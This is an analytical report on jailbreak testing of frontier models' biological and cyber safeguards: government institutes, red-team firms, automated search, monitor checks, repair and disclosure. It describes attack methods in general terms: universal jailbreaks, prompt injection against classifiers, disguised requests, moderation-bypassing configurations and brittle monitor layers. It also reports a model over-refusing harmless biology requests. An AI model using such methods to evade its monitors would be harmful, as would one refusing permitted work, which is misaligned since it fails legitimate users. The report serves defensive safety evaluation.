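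The cyber results are some guide to biology because OpenAI uses the same monitor design for both, so an attacker might be able to use a general weakness in it for either purpose. However, on OpenAI's own difficult test sets, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with UK AISI's experience in 2025 that biology is usually better defended. "Often within hours" is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate how long a biological jailbreak of GPT-5.6 would take.

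When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. In its summary of the evidence, OpenAI cites its own offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing, but does not identify the external testers or say whether they tried biological requests. Later that month, UK AISI published a test of whether Astra would carry out unsanctioned cyber attacks in simulations when nobody had asked it to cause harm. The test did not examine how the model responds to users who seek help with a weapon.

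Anthropic's September 2025 account of government testing names no model later than Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic wrote then that it was still giving both institutes access to its latest systems, so the testing may well have continued. But the account's findings cannot substitute for tests of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, all released in 2026. Some of UK AISI's published work on later Claude models addressed other subjects. In November 2025 the institute reported on whether several of these models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, acted against their users' intentions, and in 2026 it evaluated the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

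UK AISI's 2025 results do not name developers, so they cannot be used to assess Google, Meta or xAI. Any of the three could have made the system whose safeguards testers broke in ten minutes, the one that took seven hours, or neither. The exception is UK AISI's finding about open weights, which applies to any model whose weights are published. Google DeepMind and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI, but these establish only that CAISI is allowed to examine their models.

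Results from 2025 are also a weak guide to the safeguards of 2026, even at the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have added monitors that read a model's internal activations, which should make some older attacks harder. Attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

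## What private testing groups and contracted biologists found

The private tests of GPT-5 are better documented publicly than the government ones, because OpenAI published how long some of the testers worked, how many attacks they reported and how it judged the reports. The tests took place before the model's release in August 2025 and are now out of date, since OpenAI has released several newer models and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. But its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give much less detail about such tests.

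### Three campaigns against GPT-5

FAR.AI's specialists spent 80 hours in one week attacking GPT-5 through the API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. They found several weaknesses that each let them get past some of the safeguard layers. They also found a possible end-to-end attack that evaded the monitors, but it made the model's answers much worse. No attack got high-quality answers past every layer. One general-purpose technique got past some layers and would have let the testers extract some information, but OpenAI expects that using it on the public product would have triggered account enforcement.

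An attack that spoils the answers is of little use to a novice, but a more skilled attacker might improve it, as the government testers did with a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI judged that the monitor on the model's answers and some of the model's refusals were better than in earlier systems, but that other components were brittle. OpenAI was still working on some of these weaknesses when it released the model.

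Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers that satisfied ten rubrics on biological weapons. They produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. The reports fell into six kinds of attack, and OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It judged the other two to be grading errors, in which the rubric had scored a harmless answer as harmful.

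OpenAI also contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack the model through the API over ten days. About half had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. They worked about 380 hours, or 20 each, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI considered only three specific and actionable enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon. It said the monitor would have blocked all three.

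### Counting the same results in different ways

OpenAI divided the biologists' 380 hours by their 46 reports and published an average of about eight hours per report. Dividing the same hours by only the three useful reports gives about 127 hours per useful report. The table shows how much the results of the two larger campaigns depend on what counts as a success.

| Campaign | What counts as a success | Number | Rate |
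|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted biologists | Any potential jailbreak | 46 | One per 8 hours |
| Contracted biologists | A practically useful answer | 3 | One per 127 hours |
| Contracted biologists | A useful answer the monitor would have missed | 0 | None in 380 hours |
| Gray Swan | A high-quality report | 277 | One per 102 attempts |
| Gray Swan | A distinct kind of attack | 6 | One per 4,728 attempts |

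The biologists reported 46 failures in GPT-5's safeguards over 380 hours, about one every eight hours, but got nothing useful past the monitor. Critics and defenders of the safeguards could therefore both cite the same data. Engineers looking for faults to repair have good reason to count all 46 reports, since a harmless failure can reveal a flaw that matters elsewhere. The three useful answers are a better measure of the danger, but a rate based on so few is very uncertain. The biologists also shared their finds in a group chat and built on them, so several reports may describe the same weakness. OpenAI itself decided which answers were useful.

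Even from the 127-hour figure, it is hard to estimate how much effort an attacker would need, because OpenAI does not say whether any of the three methods was universal or whether each worked on only one question.

Gray Swan's 0.98% is the share of attempts that succeeded. The more usual measure is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, and the result could have looked far worse by that measure. The 277 reports average almost 28 per rubric, so participants may well have succeeded at least once on all ten rubrics, which would be a 100% success rate. OpenAI did not publish the breakdown by rubric.

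### Why "would have blocked" is weaker than a block

OpenAI's main reassurance about both campaigns is that the monitor would have stopped the harmful answers. OpenAI appears to have checked this by giving the monitor the answers the testers had already obtained. This check is almost as good as a live test if the attacker copies a finished jailbreak without changing it.

OpenAI's review is less informative about how the monitor handles an attacker who adapts. A tester who is rewarded for beating the model can stop once the harmful answer appears, and has no reason to disguise the answer from a monitor that has not yet interfered. An attacker who is blocked will change the attack and try again. The conversations in the review may therefore have been easier for the monitor to flag than those of an attacker who had spent a week trying to evade it. UK AISI, which did work against the monitor,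 found a jailbreak of GPT-5 that got past it.

A check on finished answers also does not test whether the monitor receives them, so it would miss faults like the product configurations that let material bypass moderation.

OpenAI states that a prototype of the monitoring system was running during its expert campaigns, but it does not explain why three useful answers still reached the testers in the biologists' campaign. The prototype may have missed answers that a later version caught, or it may have flagged them without blocking them.

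Gray Swan's sample included only ten examples of each of the six kinds of attack. Even if the monitor blocked all ten of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 26%. A monitor with that miss rate would block ten out of ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker would look for the kind that the monitor handled worst. Because OpenAI reviewed the same number of examples of each kind, 58 out of 60 is not an estimate for all 277 reports unless the kinds were equally common.

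In the one observation of live blocking from Gray Swan's campaign, participants who tried to jailbreak the system were blocked about once every four messages. If each attempt had been a single message, participants would have been blocked about 25 times for every successful report. On the public product, those blocks would have given OpenAI plenty of evidence against the account. But the average includes both careless and skilful attackers, and the skilful ones may have been blocked less often.

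### What different testers tend to find

The crowd's 277 reports fell into six kinds of attack, an average of about 46 per kind, which suggests that many people were finding variations on the same ideas. A crowd of this size can show which methods ordinary attackers are likely to find and how often the system stops them. It is less efficient at finding a flaw that takes days of patient work, since each participant may give up early or turn to an easier target.

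FAR.AI's testers worked about a fifth as many hours as the biologists and found the only candidate for an end-to-end attack in the three campaigns. The testers could also tell OpenAI which layers had failed and which parts of the design were brittle, details that successful prompts alone do not reveal.

Biologists are most useful for judging whether an answer matters. Of the 46 reports from the contracted group, 43 described answers that fell short of practical use, though a tester without training in biology might have mistaken many of them for dangerous failures. The comparison between the groups is rough because they had different instructions and half of the biologists were also experienced attackers.

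In another campaign, experts found a smaller difference in safety between GPT-5 and the older o3 than automated tests had. OpenAI asked people who held or were pursuing doctorates to try to create harmful conversations with both models, and they judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). When red-teamers tried to get the highest possible score on ten rubrics, the two models' results were fairly similar, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. On OpenAI's fixed set of difficult prompts, GPT-5 had given unsafe answers less than half as often as o3. A model can improve much more on prompts written in advance than against persistent experts, because the experts keep trying until something works.

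### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had already run similar campaigns on ChatGPT agent. Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates each chose a rubric and tried to get the highest score they could from an early version of the product with safeguards in place. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Only 16 of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it does not say how many submissions fell into each group. Deciding that the policy allowed the content does not make the system harder to misuse, and is reassuring only if the policy is right to allow it.

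FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer of safeguards. It concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also thought it helped to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because the monitor could then take the model's intent into account.

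### Whether novices gained from the protected system

Jailbreak tests measure what skilled attackers can extract. OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards running, would help people with little relevant knowledge. OpenAI first tried the method on red-teamers without a background in biosafety. A contractor then recruited people trained in science or technology but not in biology.

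Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating one of two biological threats. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

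| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Threat B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the effect was larger than that and found no evidence that it was (p = 0.95 for threat A and 0.99 for threat B). Failing to find a large effect doesn't alone rule one out, but p-values this close to 1 make it unlikely.

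A moderate effect remains possible. For threat A, people with ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher, and the published intervals imply a true difference anywhere from about 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Their scores also varied about twice as widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 27 points against 13 in the other group. Some people may have gained a great deal from ChatGPT agent while others did worse with it, and the people who gained most matter more for judging misuse than the average does. But the spread was about the same in both groups for threat B, so the wider spread for threat A may be due to chance.

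The test also cannot show why the novices gained so little. OpenAI reports no comparison group that used an unprotected model, so the safeguards may have blocked useful help, or the model may have had little to add to a web search. An hour-long quiz also poorly represents weeks of questions, and these novices were not experts in jailbreaking. The result is reassuring about an unskilled person who uses the protected product for an hour, but it does not cover one who has a working jailbreak published by someone else.

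### Automated search by developers

By 2026, OpenAI was using far more computing power to look for jailbreaks itself. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. Some searches improved an attack step by step, some trained an attacking model by rewarding success, and some let an attacker try many options against the target.

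The figure measures effort, and the published results cover cyber security rather than biology. OpenAI tried its best jailbreak on a set of cyber security tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly affected its abilities. With the safeguards running, the success rate was 10.0%, and after repairs it fell to zero for that attack. OpenAI says it used jailbreaks from these searches to improve the safeguards' coverage.

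Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran automated attacks on its biological and cyber safeguards, testing the model together with its other safeguards. OpenAI gives no separate biology results from those tests, and its published biology figures come from a simpler test of the model's refusals alone. For that test, OpenAI used attacking models to write a fixed set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then measured how often each model refused.

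| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra exaggerates the improvement, because the prompts were meant to defeat the older models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. The older models' scores show that an automated attacker can get past trained refusals on biology very reliably, so preventing misuse of those models depends mostly on the monitors. Results also varied among the newer models. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, failed on about a quarter of the prompts, although OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology too.

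OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra. This doesn't mean it tested Astra less than GPT-5.6, because the figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same resources.

### What outside testers added in 2026

Four private organisations tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them the monitor's written reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers, and scored their attacks with separate rubrics for biology and cyber security. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it does not name the organisations or publish the number of findings, the hours worked or the share that concerned biology. It published similarly few figures for GPT-5.5, but said that some of the testing used rubrics written by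 outside experts.

The best evidence that outside testers can find attacks that automated search misses comes from cyber security. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, despite OpenAI's very large automated search. Nobody has published a comparable result for biology. A developer's automated attackers explore the kinds of attack that its engineers thought to program or reward, and people with different experience may try other kinds.

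OpenAI found new jailbreaks for Astra that produced help with cyber attacks, but four private organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do something OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much less capable. OpenAI does not say whether the jailbreaks it found met the same criteria, how long the organisations spent testing or whether they tried biological requests.

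For the Astra tests, SecureBio supplied a set of biological requests that it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, which means it refused legitimate users almost five times as often.

On OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, even without its monitors. SecureBio's figure was lower, but the answers Astra gave to 17% of SecureBio's forbidden requests may not all have been dangerous. SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that a model's answers can vary greatly in risk. Part of the gap is probably due to a disagreement about which questions a model should refuse. A developer's automated search cannot reveal such a disagreement,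 because it checks only for breaches of the developer's own rules.

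## How developers repair weaknesses and how the repairs are checked

After a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer's engineers try to reproduce it. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that succeeded for the tester may fail for them. They also need to know which version of the model the tester attacked and which safeguards were on. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised developers to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

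### From a report to a tested repair

OpenAI described its procedure for handling jailbreaks when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A dedicated team confirms that it can reproduce the jailbreak and that OpenAI's systems missed it. The second check matters because some attacks succeed only when the tester has switched off a layer that protects the public product. The team then assesses the weakness and chooses a repair, such as patching the monitors, changing the policy or retraining the model.

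This assessment, called triage, also determines which reports engineers deal with first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on several forbidden requests. It then tried the attack on longer tasks, because it gave the highest priority to jailbreaks that let the model carry out a series of harmful steps. Both longer tests it names concern cybersecurity. Someone seeking biological help mostly wants advice to follow in a laboratory, so the same ranking may not suit biology, and OpenAI does not describe a separate one.

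Engineers then must check that the repair stops the reported attack without weakening anything else. They call the check for new weaknesses a regression test. Suppose an old monitor catches 40 of 50 known jailbreaks and a retrained one catches 48. The new monitor is better overall, but one of the two jailbreaks it misses may be one the old monitor caught. Rerunning every known jailbreak after each change would reveal this. OpenAI's tests of the monitor for ChatGPT agent included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. A complete regression test also needs harmless questions, because a monitor can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything.

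After a repair, the tester who found the weakness should try to exploit it again. Engineers tend to check the attack they received, but the tester also knows which variations nearly worked. The retest needs many attempts because the model's answers vary by chance. If an attack fails 20 times in a row after the repair, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

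When testers and engineers work in rounds, each new round starts with the repaired system, so the testers retest earlier repairs. Repairs made after the last round get the least scrutiny, and engineers often make them shortly before release.

### Shallow and deep repairs

OpenAI responded to UK AISI's reports in the summer of 2025 by correcting product settings, changing how its systems enforced its policy, and retraining its classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI found in its classifiers, improved its detection of disguised content, and restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak. The table orders these repairs roughly from shallowest to deepest. The last column is an inference from the kind of repair, because neither company reports which weaknesses remained.

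| Repair | Weakness it addressed | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting product configuration (OpenAI) | Content could enter or leave without moderation | The same mistake in another product |
| Changing how the policy was enforced (OpenAI) | Not described | Unknown |
| Patching individual flaws (Anthropic) | Prompt injection against early classifiers | Variations that the patch does not cover |
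| Retraining the monitors (OpenAI) | Universal jailbreaks of the monitors | Methods unlike those used in training |
| Broadening detection (Anthropic) | Disguised requests and answers | New forms of disguise |
| Restructuring the safeguards (Anthropic) | A universal jailbreak that exposed a whole class of weakness | Faults in the new design |

A patch is enough when the fault has a definite boundary. If a wrong setting lets some content skip the monitor, correcting the setting closes that route, and engineers can confirm the fix by sending test content the same way. They still have to look for the same mistake elsewhere, but they don't have to guess how an attacker might reword a prompt.

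Weaknesses in a trained monitor rarely have such a boundary. Suppose an attacker can exploit a weakness in 100 ways and a patch stops 90 of them. An attacker who tries the 100 ways in random order will still succeed on about the ninth attempt on average. On the public product, the attacker might lose an account making those attempts. In an automated search on an undefended copy of a similar system, they would take very little effort.

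Anthropic restructured its safeguards for this reason, but it does not describe the new architecture in its account of the government tests. The new architecture may be the exchange classifier, which is the same kind of repair because it closed the gap between the two separate classifiers instead of blocking each method that exploited the gap.

A redesign can be expensive. The exchange classifier, for example, was expensive to run until later versions reduced the cost. A redesign also makes earlier test results less informative, so testers have to retest much of the system.

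Retraining falls between a patch and a redesign. A monitor trained on several jailbreaks may learn to recognise new, related ones, or it may learn only the surface features of those examples. OpenAI says it improved its monitors against UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and measured them against the same set. It does not say whether it kept some of the jailbreaks out of training. If it trained on all of them, a high score would show only that the monitors had learned those attacks, not that they could stop others.

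Developers also cannot safely set aside weak jailbreaks during triage, because the government testers' automated system turned one into an effective universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic published its account of this weakness while it was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

### Whether repeated repair helped

The most favourable evidence is UK AISI's view, reported by OpenAI, that the full moderation system became substantially stronger between May and August 2025. The last universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and many flagged attempts, as one would expect if the repairs had closed the easier routes.

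However, OpenAI did not publish a rate from before the repairs that could be compared with one from after, such as the expert-hours needed for a universal jailbreak in the first and last rounds.

Some of the added difficulty may also have come from the testers. A team tries its best ideas first, so its later discoveries would take longer even if the repairs had only blocked the attacks it had already reported. A second team with different ideas might have found new attacks as quickly as the first team did in May. But UK AISI's testers also learned more about the system with each round, which should have made their work easier. Nobody has published data that would separate these two effects.

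In later results, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had concentrated on the system around the model for GPT-5.6, but put more work into Astra's own refusals and into tracking behaviour across conversations. New training methods and repairs of reported jailbreaks both contributed to Astra's robustness. OpenAI does not separate their effects, so the comparison does not show how much the repairs helped.

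An outside group could measure a repair more cleanly by running the same test on the system before and after it. SecureBio's BioTIER test, described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is suitable for part of this. It contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk biological requests, and the best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. Such a test would show whether a repair had made a system safer or only more reluctant to discuss biology, but not how well the system resists a person who keeps changing the attack.

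The tests of GPT-5.6 are the main reason to doubt that a few rounds of repair are enough. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, even though OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, and that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If UK AISI is right, the repairs blocked individual attacks but left much of the underlying weakness in place.

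### The repair that UK AISI could not verify

The clearest published example of an unchecked repair concerns cyber security. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received from OpenAI had a configuration problem.

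OpenAI disclosed all this in the GPT-5.5 system card, but did not explain the problem or say whether it had time to send a corrected version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* placed the fault in the "deployed version", which would suggest that the public product had it too. OpenAI's firsthand account refers to "the version provided", which implies only that the testers' copy was faulty.

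OpenAI had other evidence about the repaired system. Its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that later configurations better resisted previously observed attacks, and the launch version blocked every severe cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI did not say the same about UK AISI's jailbreak. The updates may well have stopped it, but UK AISI, the only group known to have developed the attack, could not confirm this, and readers have no result from the final version to compare with the six hours.

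No biological case is documented in as much detail, but several have a similar gap. OpenAI patched the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent but did not say in its later account whether the government testers retried them on the updated system. For GPT-5, OpenAI was still patching the one jailbreak that passed every layer when it published the system card, and it did not mention retesting that repair in its account five weeks later.

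OpenAI checked the launch version of GPT-5.5 against the severe biological jailbreaks it had verified, but it does not say whether the red-teamers ran the check or tried to adapt their attacks to the repairs. Anthropic gave the institutes successive versions of its classifiers, so the institutes could retest earlier fixes, but Anthropic does not report which fixes held.

Developers could close this gap by reporting, for each serious weakness, whether whoever found it retested the repair on the version customers received. They could do this without describing the attack.

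### Repair after release

Some jailbreaks are found only after a product is public. OpenAI's remediation team for ChatGPT agent therefore watches social media, receives reports from a bounty programme, and looks for jailbreaks in users' biological queries. It also regularly reviews the weaknesses it has found. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised to run its automated attacks continuously after launch and to keep a rapid-response team.

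OpenAI justified releasing ChatGPT agent partly by its ability to repair weaknesses quickly. The company accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch. It considered the risk low enough because such attacks would be hard to find, it would ban people who sought dangerous biological content, and it expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and respond to them. If an attacker needs weeks or months of help, a repair within days would cut the project short.

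That reasoning is strongest for a jailbreak that its discoverer posts online. Social-media monitoring and bounty programmes won't reveal a method that an attacker keeps private, so OpenAI would have to spot it in the attacker's conversations. That is harder if the method also gets past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has reported how quickly it fixed the hijacking flaws that CAISI found, but its account of the work with UK AISI gives no repair times for biological jailbreaks.

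The best-documented repair of a released model again concerns cyber security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

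In the meantime Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic published no figures from CAISI's test, and the 99% covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

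Anthropic argued that the weakness had been minor because every other model it tried, including some much less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it judged that the technique had unblocked only requests of this kind. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making it, and the government had no agreed scale for checking it.

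Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily someone could obtain the method. The partners wrote it for cyber attacks, but the same criteria would make sense in biology. A private method that yields only textbook facts should score low, and a published universal jailbreak of a highly capable model should score high. It would be harder in biology to score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, because testers cannot safely try out a biological attack to see how much the model's help adds.

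Anthropic also committed to telling the government about significant jailbreaks and sharing new safeguards for independent testing. If it keeps that commitment for biological safeguards, CAISI could check repairs made both before and after release.

### Disclosure rules borrowed from software security

Outsiders can help with repairs only if they have somewhere to report weaknesses. For ordinary software, NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach someone who can fix the problem. NCSC and UK AISI adapted this approach to AI safeguards in 2025. Professional Security reported that they proposed principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on UK AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

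They advised defining what counts as a success and fixing the weaknesses found in internal reviews before inviting reports. They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme does not make a model safer by itself. They left open how to judge severity when the developer does not know where its model will be used, and how companies should handle an attack that works on several models.

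Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had not taken the first step of offering a channel for reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Few of these companies can be developers of the most capable models, so the figures describe the wider industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). To report jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons, researchers have to gain admission to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. But its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable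 5 lets anyone submit a report, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced help with a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says developers listen to his organisation but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. These accounts do not show how often developers respond in these ways, and nobody outside the companies can check without published repair times.

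Confidentiality is a particular problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a researcher bound to secrecy by one developer may be unable to warn the others, so their models stay vulnerable. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes these universal jailbreaks as problems that companies need to coordinate on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and publish how long each took. CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, does similar work for software. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers are free to ignore the reports.

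Google, by contrast, considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about an answer but not describe the jailbreak that produced it. They also object that some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's point is fair for weaknesses that require a redesign, but engineers can start a redesign sooner if they know about the attack, and they can fix a wrong setting almost immediately.

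Developers also can't fully copy the rules for disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw after most users have installed the update helps other engineers avoid it, but a dangerous biological answer stays dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after the repair or after a fixed period.

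### Why a public model cannot be patched

These procedures depend on the developer controlling the system people use. When OpenAI changes a monitor, every request to its servers passes through the new version. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but an attacker who has the old one has no reason to switch.

Fixing a jailbreak would achieve little against an attacker who can remove the model's refusals altogether. *Policy Pulse* points out that disclosure programmes for such models now have to account for modified copies that no developer controls.

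A confidentiality period can't protect those copies either. It normally ends when the developer has repaired the product, but the old copies remain vulnerable however long the researcher waits to disclose the weakness. The developer's last chance to repair a weakness in a public model is before releasing the weights.

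## What a short test can and cannot show

Developers can fix a weakness before release only if someone finds it in time, and testers often have just a week or two to look. Finding a working jailbreak proves that the tested version has a weakness, but finding none shows only that people with the testers' skills and access are unlikely to find one very quickly. FAR.AI's specialists, for example, got no high-quality answers past all of GPT-5's safeguards in 80 hours.

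### Eighty hours without a jailbreak

Suppose testers find end-to-end jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, so that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. The chance that they find none in t hours is

P(none in t hours) = exp(−rt),

and the average time to the first discovery is 1/r. If a system takes 100 expert-hours to break on average, r is 0.01, and the chance that the system passes an 80-hour test is exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45. Almost half of such tests would find nothing. An attacker can be lucky too, since about one search in ten would succeed within the first 11 hours.

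The formula also gives the most that testers can conclude from a search that finds no jailbreak. An 80-hour search has a 5% chance of finding nothing if exp(−80r) = 0.05, which makes r about 0.037 and the average time to a jailbreak about 27 hours. If the average were shorter, the search would have had more than a 95% chance of finding one. Finding nothing in 80 hours therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that a jailbreak takes more than about 27 hours on average, but not the claim that it takes more than 80. As a rule of thumb, testers have to search without success for three times as long as the average they want to claim, so a claim of 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of testing.

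The table shows the chance that a search finds nothing, for systems of different strengths.

| Average time to find a jailbreak | 80-hour test | 160-hour test | 600-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 45% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 500 hours | 85% | 73% | 30% |
| 2,000 hours | 96% | 92% | 74% |

A short test is good at exposing a weak system but poor at distinguishing a good one from an excellent one. Suppose a developer thinks before the test that the average time to find a jailbreak is equally likely to be 20 hours or 200. After 80 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the chance that it is 20 falls from 50% to under 3%. If the two possibilities are instead 200 and 2,000 hours, the same result lowers the chance that it is 200 only from 50% to 41%.

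When testers do find a jailbreak, the average time needed to find one is still uncertain. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, one discovery after six hours is consistent with any average from about 1.6 to 240 hours (95% confidence interval). The discovery proves that the weakness exists, but another team might need much more or much less time to find it.

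### Where the formula fails

Testers learn as they work, so their rate of success usually rises. Suppose a team needs the first 40 of its 80 hours to understand the system and has no real chance of success until then. If it finds nothing, only the last 40 hours count as evidence, and they support only the conclusion that someone who already knows the system would need at least 13 more hours on average. A returning team has less to learn, so 80 hours of its testing provide more evidence than 80 hours from a new team. OpenAI uses some of the same private groups for many launches, partly so that they get to know its safeguards and biological taxonomy and don't have to start from scratch with each model. The rate can also fall once a team has used up its best ideas, and extending the test then adds less evidence than the formula suggests.

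Hours split among many people are not equivalent to the same number of hours from one team. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 worked about 380 hours in total and, by OpenAI's assessment, got nothing useful past the monitor. The formula would convert this to an average of more than 127 hours. But each biologist worked only about 20 hours, and some attacks take one person much longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifier, the only attack that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail took 100 hours to discover. Nineteen people working separately for 20 hours each might never have found it, though sharing discoveries, as the biologists did, would have helped.

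Published discovery times can mislead in the other direction. Four attacks on Anthropic's older pair of classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. That average leaves out everyone who searched and failed. For the final version of the classifiers, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, while the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. A developer that quoted only the total could make its system look almost 60 times as hard to break as the 30-hour figure suggests.

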